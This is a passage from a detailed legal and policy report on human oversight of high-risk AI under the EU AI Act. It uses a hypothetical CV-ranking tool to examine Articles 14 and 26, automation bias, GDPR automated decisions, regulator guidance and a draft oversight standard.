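The Act's text provides for all three. Söderlund's main concern is whether authorities will use their access, since they largely decide when to investigate. Notified bodies could reduce the need for such investigations by finding faults before sale, but they have almost no role in Annex III because the Commission wanted to limit the burden on companies and give notified bodies time to expand. Söderlund points out that EU law on medical devices requires outside assessment for software that recommends or makes decisions, and asks whether some Annex III uses pose comparable risks. Outside assessment also has limits, because a model that passes on one set of data can fail badly on another.

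Söderlund wrongly describes a notified body as optional for Annex III systems in general once harmonised standards exist. Only biometric providers have that option. A hiring firm can pay a private auditor, but the official procedure remains self-assessment. Söderlund also suggests that trade secrecy may shrink when companies follow published standards, because the information would no longer be secret. This seems too hopeful, since everyone can know from a public standard that the firm must measure bias without knowing its data or results.

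The central argument describes the Act accurately, but the public will still get some information. The EU database will show that the ranking tool exists and what it is for, and will include its instructions for use. Rejected applicants, journalists and researchers will not be able to check the evidence behind the firm's declaration. If an authority looks at that evidence and does nothing, these outsiders may be unable to tell whether the tool was sound or the authority was too busy. Qualified transparency therefore depends heavily on how well states equip their authorities.

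### Late authorities

Every member state must have at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies. If it has several market surveillance authorities, one serves as the single point of contact. States were supposed to do this by August 2025. Almost a year later, the European Parliament and Council cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. They did not say which states were late or how many.

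Germany was among the countries that missed the deadline. In September 2025 its digital ministry published a draft law that would give the leading role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, post and energy networks. An existing regulator has inspectors, lawyers and experience with large companies, which should save time, but the agency would still need people who can test a hiring tool for bias.

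The Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff, with expertise in areas ranging from AI and data protection to fundamental rights. Söderlund points to the discouraging precedent of underfunded data protection authorities, and cites legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Borgesius, who called the budget estimates for enforcing the AI Act "dangerously optimistic". More than 60% of EU companies already report difficulty filling specialist vacancies, and most can probably pay more than a public authority. Unequal funding could also lead countries to apply the same rules differently.

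New York City's enforcement department missed most of the potential problems that state auditors later found in published audits of hiring tools. An EU authority will have much stronger powers, but it can use them only on faults it recognises.

National authorities can get help from the independent scientists who advise the AI Office, though they may have to pay a fee. The AI Office can charge companies for the cost of investigating their breaches. The amendments also entitle it to "adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal EU budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a particular number of staff.

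### Public audit offices

Public audit offices check how public bodies spend money and do their work. Their oversight is more open because they report to parliament and usually to the public. If a city council or ministry used the ranking tool, an audit office with the right mandate could examine it without waiting for a complaint. Audit offices normally can't examine a private employer's use of the tool.

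The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a framework for auditing AI in 2021. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each, it lists good practices, questions to ask, and procedures for collecting evidence. An auditor of the ranking tool might ask who is responsible for it, whether the old applications suit the purpose, how accurate the scores are, and who would notice if they got worse. The auditor would also have to look for evidence to support the answers, such as test results and minutes.

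The Netherlands Court of Audit applied a similar approach to nine algorithms in use by Dutch public bodies and published the results in 2022. Its criteria covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. Only three algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police, for instance, did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely. Two other public bodies had outsourced their algorithms without clear agreements on who was responsible for what, a mistake an employer buying a ranking tool could easily repeat.

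The auditors examined only nine algorithms and did not choose them at random, so their results cannot be used to estimate how common such faults are across the Dutch government. But they did tell parliament and the public which systems had which defects, which a confidential investigation might never have done. An audit office generally cannot order a ministry to switch an algorithm off, so it relies on parliament, the press and the ministry's wish to avoid another bad report to get faults fixed.

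## What does Article 14 require, clause by clause?

An auditor or authority checking whether people can oversee the ranking tool needs a legal standard, and for high-risk systems the five paragraphs of Article 14 supply most of it. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the date from which these paragraphs apply, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* marks none of them as changed. Article 14 is addressed to the provider, and the deployer's duties are in Article 26. Much of the legal argument is about how the two articles fit together.

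### Design, aim and measures

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. For the ranking tool, this concerns what the recruiter can see and do on her screen. If she gets only names and scores, with the CVs locked in another program, the provider has probably breached paragraph 1, however accurate the scores are.

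Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a provider could easily foresee that a hurried recruiter might ignore everyone below 60 points, even though the instructions tell her to read all the CVs. Paragraph 2 does not cover the risk that a tool wastes the employer's money by ranking mediocre applicants too highly, if it treats everyone fairly.

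The paragraph also emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The firm therefore can't sell a tool that misreads a fifth of all CVs and rely on recruiters to correct the errors.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The firm might build in a button that holds back rejections, and also instruct employers to have a recruiter read 20 low-scoring CVs a week without seeing the scores. It could try to rely on instructions alone, which is cheap, but it would have to show that they are enough for a tool that affects people's careers.

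### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **(a) Understand and monitor the system.** The recruiter needs to know that the tool misreads two-column CVs, and to be able to spot unexpected results. She does not need to know how the model computes a score.
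- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act describes this as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. It is especially concerned with systems that give people recommendations, as the ranking tool does.
- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 62 does not mean a 62% chance that the applicant will do the job well, and the firm has to help her avoid that mistake.
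- **(d) Decide against the output.** In any particular situation, she can choose not to use the tool, or can disregard, override or reverse its result. To reverse a rejection that has already gone out, she needs some way to put the applicant back on the list.
- **(e) Intervene or stop the system.** It must come to a halt in a safe state. If she stops the tool after it has scored 300 of 500 CVs, no rejections should go out, and the other 200 applicants should not end up at the bottom with zero points.

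The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" limits all five. If the tool only scores CVs overnight and sends nothing to applicants, an emergency stop adds little, and a simple off switch may be enough. The firm would have trouble making the same argument about overrides, because letting a recruiter change a score takes almost no effort. But the firm itself first judges what is proportionate, in its own conformity assessment.

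These four paragraphs do not require a person to approve every output. An on-the-loop arrangement, in which rejections go out unless the recruiter stops them, can comply with Article 14 if she has a real opportunity to stop them. The article also sets no minimum review time per case or minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 requires approval only for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The ranking tool does not identify anyone, so no second recruiter has to confirm its scores.

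The word "separately" matters because a second check catches fewer extra errors when it depends on the first. Suppose each checker catches 80% of false matches. If they judge independently, both miss 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, 20% get through, the same as with one checker. Real pairs probably fall between these rates, because a blurred photo is likely to mislead both people.

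The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is significant because a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The rest of Article 14 still applies there. Article 26 also bars the police from making a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the basis of output from a system that identifies people from earlier recordings. Review by one officer might satisfy that rule.

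### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The amended Act, as copied in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, has the same wording. The article does not define the four terms, but they are easy to apply to the recruiter. She should be able to recognise a good nurse's CV (competence), know this tool's typical faults (training), be allowed to depart from the ranking (authority), and have enough time and a technician to call (support).

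The employer must follow the firm's instructions for using the tool but can organise its own staff and resources. If the instructions call for someone to read 20 low-scoring CVs each week, the employer can decide who reads them and when, but it can't skip the reading.

If the employer has reason to consider that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, the employer must inform the firm and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. This threshold is fairly low. If a recruiter finds five well-qualified nurses with career breaks among the bottom ten applicants, she has not proved that the tool is at fault, but the employer arguably has enough reason to act. Because the duty falls on the employer, the recruiter's report must reach somebody who can suspend the tool.

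The employer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Before using the system on its own staff, for instance to choose whom to promote, it must inform them and their representatives.

### How the wording changed

Article 14 lists what the person overseeing an AI system should be able to do and leaves the provider to decide where in the process to put that person. It uses none of the three labels in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines (in the loop, on the loop and in command).

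The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained the two most disputed elements of Article 14. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) summarises the article's first paragraph as requiring systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), a legal analysis of the clause on automation bias, says the proposal included that clause too.

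Lawmakers weakened paragraph 4 in two places. The proposal called for overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, which the final text changes to "properly understand". This is more realistic, since nobody fully understands a large neural network, but also easier to satisfy. The proposal also qualified the five abilities only with "as appropriate to the circumstances". The intermediate draft in Algolia's *Article 14* adds "and proportionate", which remains in the final Act and makes it easier for a provider to argue that a measure would cost too much.

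Other changes made the rules stricter. The two people who verify a biometric match must now be competent and verify it separately, although lawmakers also added the exception for police and border authorities. Article 26 now requires deployers to assign capable overseers, which the proposal did not.

Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion that explained the automation bias clause. It warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, cited experiments, and called for training and safer design. The final Act's recitals contain no such passage, so companies have to deal with a bias that the Act names but hardly explains.

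### What "effectively" means

On a narrow reading of paragraph 1, the firm complies if a competent and attentive recruiter *could* catch the tool's errors with the interface the firm provides. The wording supports this reading, because the provider must make oversight possible and "enable" overseers. The firm also doesn't control how many applications an employer gives each recruiter.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal test, so a provider has to find out whether its oversight measures achieve their purpose. They think the requirement would be meaningless otherwise.

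They are right that a measure nobody has checked is a poor basis for calling oversight effective, particularly since paragraph 2 makes reducing risk the aim. But a firm with a thousand customers can't guarantee what happens at each one. A sensible middle reading is that the firm must be able to show that people like the intended recruiters, working under the conditions in its instructions, catch enough of the errors that matter.

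The Act does not say how many errors overseers must correct. Suppose recruiters in a trial correct 10 of the 40 scores that were wrongly low. Their oversight reduces the harm by a quarter. If the firm could raise that to 30 corrections by showing each CV beside its score, it has hardly minimised the risk. If no affordable change would help, 10 might be acceptable, or the authority might conclude that the tool itself is too inaccurate to sell.

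Official guidance on such questions is not yet available. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission has announced further guidelines on the requirements. According to the European Parliament's research service, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

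### Is a warning about automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier write that, as far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify. A firm could print "do not rely too heavily on the scores" in its manual and consider the duty met. They argue that the article should instead require measures that make automation bias less likely.

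Their second objection is that the clause binds only the provider, which controls the screen design and the instructions. Psychological research also links automation bias to workload, training, accountability and the working environment, most of which the employer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the clause together with Article 26, and conclude that deployers must help overseers stay aware of the bias as far as deployers control its causes. This interpretation is plausible, as they say, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias and a court could disagree.

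The literal reading has some support, because the clause refers to awareness, and a lighter workload may reduce errors without making anyone more aware. But the firm must also satisfy paragraph 1, and a warning in the manual does not make oversight effective if the screen shows the score in large green figures and hides the CV behind three clicks. Much of what Laux and Ruschemeier want from providers can be based on that paragraph, and much of what they want from employers on the duty to give overseers "necessary support".

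A firm could also encourage too much doubt. People sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person, a tendency known as *algorithm aversion*, which Article 14 does not mention. Constant reminders in the tool to doubt its scores might lead recruiters to override correct ones, which would expose applicants to the recruiters' own prejudices. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human error to letting machines take over decisions. This is speculative, since they also found little in the legislative history to explain the choice.

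Even with a settled interpretation, automation bias would be hard to prove in court. A recruiter who accepted one bad score may have thought about it carefully and reached the wrong conclusion. Proving bias normally requires evidence from many decisions or an experiment, and re-creating a workplace for one is expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight. For example, an expert who sees in the logs that a recruiter approved 200 rejections in ten minutes, an average of three seconds each, could reasonably infer that she was not checking them.

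An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from other researchers in which a provider uses the four-fifths rule to detect unfairness. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews:

0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

The result is below the provider's limit, but one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might see no unfairness here, and a court would apply discrimination law, which does not depend on the provider's threshold. It would be hard to blame automation bias for the overseer's failure to intervene when it isn't clear that she should have.

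Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. An authority would then have something definite to check. Small firms might struggle to keep up with the research, so a regularly updated checklist seems more workable than a general duty to follow the literature.

### When a sound measure fails in use

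Suppose the firm has built a halt button and a wrongful rejection goes out anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier think it unclear how to divide responsibility precisely between provider and deployer. The wording of the two articles suggests some answers, though no court has tested them:

| What went wrong | Who probably answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The button did not stop the email | Firm | The measure it built in does not work |
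| Nobody had told the recruiter about the button, although the instructions explain it | Employer | She lacked the necessary training |
| The employer hid the CVs from recruiters, against the instructions | Employer | It did not use the tool as instructed |
| Trained recruiters with enough time accept almost every score because of the screen design | Firm | People cannot effectively oversee the tool |
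| The recruiter had 600 applications to check that day | Employer, and perhaps the firm | She lacked support, and the firm may have given no guidance on workload |
| Everything was in order and she missed one bad score | Perhaps nobody under these articles | Neither article requires overseers to catch every error |

The case of the overloaded recruiter is the hardest, because each company can blame the other. The firm would want to show that it had tested the button with recruiters and stated how many applications one person can handle. The employer would want to show that it had kept to that number.

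Neither article imposes a duty on the recruiter personally. That partly answers Green's concern that oversight rules shift blame to the operator, but the recruiter's employer could still discipline her for the mistake.

### When the GDPR treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Losing the chance of a job very likely counts as a significant effect. The rule already applies to tools of any age.

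Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply when a recruiter oversees a hiring tool, because of the EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that lenders use when they decide on loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the judgment, the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated score. A decision can therefore count as automated even if a person at the bank had both the formal and the actual power to decide otherwise.

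They conclude that an employer can meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. Suppose a recruiter has been trained, sees every CV and can override any score. Over a year, 1,000 applicants score below 60, and she interviews none of them. The tool and the employer's arrangements may satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, because she could have intervened. But under Article 22 of the GDPR, the pattern suggests that the score determined the outcome. The employer would then need to rely on one of that article's exceptions, and would usually have to let rejected applicants ask for a person to reconsider.

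In a joint opinion on the 2021 proposal, the EU's data protection authorities were more hopeful, writing that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. The two positions are compatible if "qualified" means that the overseer's judgment affects results, but it is unclear how much involvement is enough. If the recruiter had interviewed 30 of the 1,000, lawyers could argue either way about the other 970. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision.

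The employer would normally be responsible for complying with Article 22, because it decides how to process the applicants' data. Laux and Ruschemeier considered whether the firm might share this responsibility, since Article 14 gives it a role in oversight. They concluded that the firm is not responsible if it only supplies the tool and does not influence how the employer processes the data.

### Human involvement and the high-risk class

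The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 explain why leaving the final decision to a recruiter does not exempt the firm from Article 14. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, and adding a person does not change the ranking tool's purpose. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing it took a system out of that class.

The draft includes an example that closely resembles the ranking tool, a system that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores and a list of top candidates. Recruiters may review, override or supplement these results, but the Commission still classes the system as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The tool does not have to determine who gets the job to be high-risk, as long as it appreciably influences the process.

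Human involvement can help a provider in a more limited way, because the division of work between person and machine can help show that a system meets one of the conditions for exemption from the high-risk class. These conditions cover systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, do preparatory work, improve work a person has already completed, or look for patterns in past decisions. For example, software that converts CVs to a common format may be exempt, but software that sorts information into "useful" and "less useful" for the person assessing it probably does more than a narrow procedural task. A firm can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting its tool into a harmless reading component and a separate scoring component, because the draft treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system.

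A system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exemption, even when those people are the overseers. The draft describes software that checks recruiters' decisions for departures from earlier patterns. This software could qualify for an exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Laux and Ruschemeier object to the exemption for systems that detect such patterns. The exemption covers systems not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review", but the reviewer may defer to the software because of automation bias. The system would still be exempt from Article 14, including its clause on automation bias. The draft, published a year after their article, partly addresses this objection. It requires a meaningful and comprehensive review, in which the reviewer also considers what went into the original assessment.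 But the provider still decides for itself, before sale, whether its system qualifies, and it may not know how carefully its customers' staff will carry out that review.

The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. No final version appears to have been published by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding either, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from them, so a firm that classifies its ranking tool differently should keep a record of its reasons.

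## What must providers and deployers set up in practice?

Articles 14 and 26 leave most practical arrangements for oversight to the software firm and the employer. Neither article specifies, for example, how many CVs a recruiter may check in a day or who decides when two recruiters disagree. Several authorities have published advice on such questions, and a European standard is in preparation.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a useful way to sort the arrangements. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

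- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks, while giving other people's interests due weight.

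In their view, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the result. A recruiter whose halt button does nothing is therefore ineffective, but not to blame for the rejections.

All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough. If "sufficient" knowledge means enough to catch the error, an overseer who meets the conditions is effective almost by definition. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out in advance why an arrangement might fail than for proving that oversight is effective.

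### What is law and what is advice

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph in a guide for companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a more practical approach in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In May 2026 it turned that report into a list of arrangements, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), addresses a different legal question. Its questions help an organisation judge whether a person's involvement is substantial enough that a decision is not "solely" automated under the GDPR.

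None of this advice is binding. AESIA planned to update its guide after the amendments to the AI Act. The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves and warns against using it as a formal compliance test. The Dutch text was a consultation draft that the authority intended to revise later in 2025.

| Arrangement | Law for the hiring tool, from December 2027 | Advice |
|---|---|---|
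| Override | The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse a result, as appropriate and proportionate (Article 14) | Put this power in the job description, and record and analyse every override (EDPS) |
| Stopping the tool | The overseer must be able to stop it, with the same qualification (Article 14), and the employer must suspend use if it has reason to see a risk (Article 26) | Protect staff who stop the tool from reprisals (EDPS) |
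| Workload | Overseers need the "necessary support" (Article 26) | Set a maximum for each shift (EDPS) |
| Second reviewer | No duty, since the two-person rule covers only remote biometric identification | Have a second person independently check decisions with a high impact (EDPS) |
| Escalation | The employer must report risks to the firm and the authority (Article 26) | Write down who settles a disagreement (EDPS) |
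| Training | Overseers need the "necessary training" (Article 26) | Assess what staff have learned (AESIA) and practise on known failures (EDPS) |
| Logs | The firm and the employer must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Examine a fixed share, for example 10% (EDPS) |

The advice could still matter in a legal dispute. If an employer gave recruiters no training on known failures, it would have to explain why it considered its training adequate even though public guidance had recommended such exercises.

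### Power to change the outcome

The firm has to build controls that let the recruiter correct a misread CV, change a score, put a rejected applicant back on the list and hold back emails. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence. Examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace where her decisions are ignored by default. The firm can rule out the first by testing the button, but only the employer can prevent the second.

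An employer can prevent staff from using their formal power to override an algorithm, as happened in Poland's public job centres. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result. According to the EDPS report, however, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A better-designed override control would not have removed these obstacles.

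The employer should therefore put the power to override in the recruiter's job description and make sure her manager respects it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, went further in her advice on the European Commission's own use of AI. She proposed that internal procedures encourage overseers to depart from a system's suggestions in specific situations, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability*. The Polish advisers had formal permission to depart from their system's suggestions but lacked this encouragement.

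The recruiter also needs authority to stop the whole tool if she suspects a fault that affects many applicants. The EDPS checklist includes a formal mechanism for this, with protection against reprisals. Without such a mechanism, the employer may struggle to meet its legal duty to suspend use. If the recruiter discovers on a Friday evening that the tool is rejecting everyone with a career break, and only the head of personnel may stop it, hundreds of rejection emails could go out before Monday.

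The checklist also covers disagreements between two overseers, and between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence in its output. It recommends a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management. For a nurse's application, the tie-breaker might be the head of nursing. The employer must also decide what happens to the application in the meantime, so that a scheduled rejection doesn't go out before the two recruiters' disagreement is resolved.

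Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who must file a report after every override may avoid overriding when she cannot easily explain her reasons. But without records, the employer cannot learn from her corrections. The employer could reduce the problem by letting the recruiter choose a reason from a short list and having the tool record acceptances in the same way as overrides, so that accepting a score takes as much effort as changing it.

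### Access to the necessary knowledge

The EDPS checklist recommends explaining the system's reasoning in plain language and showing a confidence score with each output. A recruiter could use a low confidence score to decide which CVs to read most carefully. But numbers can also weaken her judgement. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then begins to doubt this because an algorithm gave the candidate a 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The interviewer's impression is harder to explain than the number, although it may be better founded.

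People tend to hold on to whatever they see first, an effect known as anchoring. The firm could therefore build a mode in which the recruiter rates a CV before the tool shows its score, confidence and reasons. Sterz and colleagues note that making people think about a case first seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, but makes them less willing to accept the system. It also takes time, so an employer might use this mode for 20 CVs in every 200 and compare the two sets of ratings.

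The overseer may also need information that the tool does not have. In an example from the Dutch authority, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for starting late, but a person could quickly see that he had been at the dentist. A recruiter might need to call an applicant about an unexplained gap in her CV. These questions can be intrusive, and people have biases too, so the authority suggests training staff to judge when further investigation is useful. The EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't need.

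Article 26 requires overseers to be trained. From February 2025, Article 4 of the original Act also required providers and deployers to take measures to give staff who work with AI systems sufficient "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The Commission later proposed replacing this general duty with encouragement from public authorities, so employers should check the amended wording.

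A general course on AI would teach the recruiter little about this particular tool. The EDPS checklist includes mandatory training before first use, exercises based on known failures, and lessons on automation bias. AESIA adds an assessment of what staff have learned and a mode in which the system makes deliberate errors to test whether staff trust it too much. For the ranking tool, the firm could supply 30 practice CVs, some with two columns or career breaks, and ask the recruiter to find those the tool had misread. The firm can write these exercises well because it hears about faults from many customers. The employer can add cases from its own vacancies.

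The recruiter's training also goes out of date. If the firm retrains the tool so that it reads two-column CVs correctly but misreads foreign qualifications, a recruiter trained on the old exercise will focus on the wrong CVs. The EDPS therefore recommends reviewing the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes.

Some jobs require more knowledge than one person is likely to have. The Dutch authority asks whether the assessor could make the decision without the algorithm and whether she understands how it reaches its results. If no single person can do both, the authority suggests a "team in the loop". A senior nurse might judge the qualifications while a technician explains what the score measures.

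### Self-control and workload

An overseer who has all the necessary controls and information can still be too tired or bored to use them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check the points it had given for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.

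Participants also wanted a clear role, a meaningful contribution and contact with colleagues. The workshops are evidence of how people experience oversight, not of how many errors they catch. The short time limit probably explains some of the frustration, but employers impose time limits too.

The EDPS report omits part of this condition when it summarises the work of Sterz and colleagues. It replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. This largely repeats the first condition and leaves out fatigue and wandering attention. The report discusses working hours and review time separately, but an employer that copied only its four-item list could overlook them.

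On workload, the EDPS checklist recommends a maximum for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, rotation between tasks, and breaks after emotionally demanding decisions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that no single review time suits every decision, and asks whether staff have a daily minimum to reach. Neither gives a number, so the employer has to work out its own. Suppose a vacancy closes, the tool marks 300 applicants for rejection, and the emails go out after one working day. A recruiter who needs five minutes per CV and spends six hours a day on the task can read

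6 × 60 / 5 = 72 CVs

The other 228 applicants receive a rejection that nobody has checked. The employer could assign five recruiters or delay the rejection emails by five working days. The firm could help by adding a setting that holds each email until someone has opened the CV, although a hurried recruiter could still open the CV without reading it.

Another option is to review fewer cases. Sterz and colleagues suggest that support software could preselect the outputs that need a person's attention. This moves part of the oversight to the software, and the recruiter would never see a wrongful rejection that the software had classed as safe. Adding some randomly chosen CVs from the "safe" group would give her a chance to notice such mistakes. The Dutch authority recommends a similar mixture to stop staff from blindly trusting an algorithm's selection.

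### Fitting intentions

Even an attentive recruiter may have reasons to leave an error uncorrected. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If she can correct unfairness only by inviting people who appear less suitable, her two duties conflict.

Targets can make the conflict much worse. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), a system compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent notices of supposed debts. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS report, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

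The employer has most of the influence here. It can stop judging overseers by how fast they fill vacancies, or give part of the checking to someone who does not have to fill them. The firm can at least avoid an interface that shows how many CVs each recruiter handles per hour.

The EDPS checklist proposes performance indicators such as the rate of detected errors and the frequency of overrides. These are helpful signals but could do harm as targets, because a recruiter who has to override 5% of scores can do so by changing scores at random. A very low override rate could mean either that the tool is accurate or that nobody is checking.

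The authorities differ in how they describe the overseer's responsibility. AESIA tries to counter automation bias by making the people who interact with the system aware that they bear final responsibility for a prediction or decision. The EDPS recommends investigating the causes of failures, "not scapegoating". The EDPS approach fits the Act better, since the legal duties fall on the firm and the employer, although a sense of responsibility may well make a recruiter more careful. The EDPS approach is also more likely to reveal mistakes, because a recruiter who expects punishment for approving a bad score has a reason to keep quiet if she notices the mistake later.

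### A completed template for the hiring tool

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting such arrangements, which begins with the task the AI system supports. Here, the employer wants to find suitable applicants, and the main risk is that qualified people lose interviews because of a misread CV or a biased score. The tool produces a score from 0 to 100, the recruiter decides whom to invite, and the personnel department sets the rules.

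The rest of the template describes each layer of oversight and its four steps. The numbers below are examples that an employer would have to adapt.

| | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Catch wrong scores before applicants lose interviews | Find faults that affect many applicants | Find breaches of the law or the contract |
| Personnel | Recruiter trained on the tool's known failures | Technician | Compliance officer |
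| Technology | CV beside the score; warning about unusual layouts | Dashboard of scores and overrides by group and layout | Logs, complaints and override records |
| Organisation | At most 72 CVs a day; a named deputy | Must answer the recruiter within two working days | Reports to the head of personnel |
| Monitor | Reads every CV marked for rejection | Compares groups and layouts each month | Examines 10% of decisions each quarter |
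| Assess risk | Could this person be qualified? | Does the fault affect one group more than others? | Could the fault amount to discrimination? |
| Decide | Uses her own judgement; doubtful cases stay on the list | Acts if the tool misreads more than 1% of any layout | Decides within five working days whether use may continue |
| Intervene | Corrects the score or holds the email | Turns off scoring for that layout and informs the firm | Suspends the tool and makes sure the required reports go out |

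Here too, each overseer might leave a check to the other, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found in their own hiring case. The recruiter might assume that the technician's dashboard will show any problem with two-column CVs, while the technician assumes that the recruiter reads each of those CVs anyway.

A second reviewer can create the same problem. Suppose a recruiter working alone catches 80% of wrongful rejections and misses 20%. The employer adds a colleague, and each of them now relies on the other and catches only 50%. Even if their mistakes are independent, together they miss

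0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

The employer pays for two reviewers and gets a worse result than it had with one. The figures are invented, but they show why it is important that reviewers work independently, as the EDPS advises. Each reviewer could record a verdict before seeing the other's, and the employer could track how often they disagree.

Naming the overseers is only a first step. In the example that Gaube and colleagues completed, the overseers decide at their own discretion and document their work by reporting to the other layers. The example has no deadlines or numerical limits for action. Adding deadlines and limits, as in the table above, makes it easier to see who failed to act, though a 1% error limit is useful only if someone regularly measures the error rate.

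### The draft standard on human oversight

A technical standard could eventually replace some of this improvisation. CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18229-3 is devoted to human oversight and belongs to the same series as the draft on logging. AESIA's December 2025 guide still listed human oversight under the first part of the series, which suggests that the structure changed during drafting.

According to its contents page, the draft standard starts from the provider's risk management, including how quickly someone must react and what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible. It then covers measures for reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. For example, a recruiter might review results by checking last week's rejections, or intervene after a warning about a misread CV.

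Other headings correspond closely to Article 14. They cover separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, a transition to a safe state, training material, and measures that the deployer carries out. For the deployer's measures, the draft includes conditions and limits on the remaining risk, which could make it harder for the firm to solve a design problem by adding an instruction to the manual.

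One heading in the draft standard is "Testing for automation bias". If the final text requires such tests, a firm that only warns recruiters about the bias could not claim to follow the standard in full. However, the passage on automation bias is less than a page long, compared with about three pages of rules for remote biometric identification.

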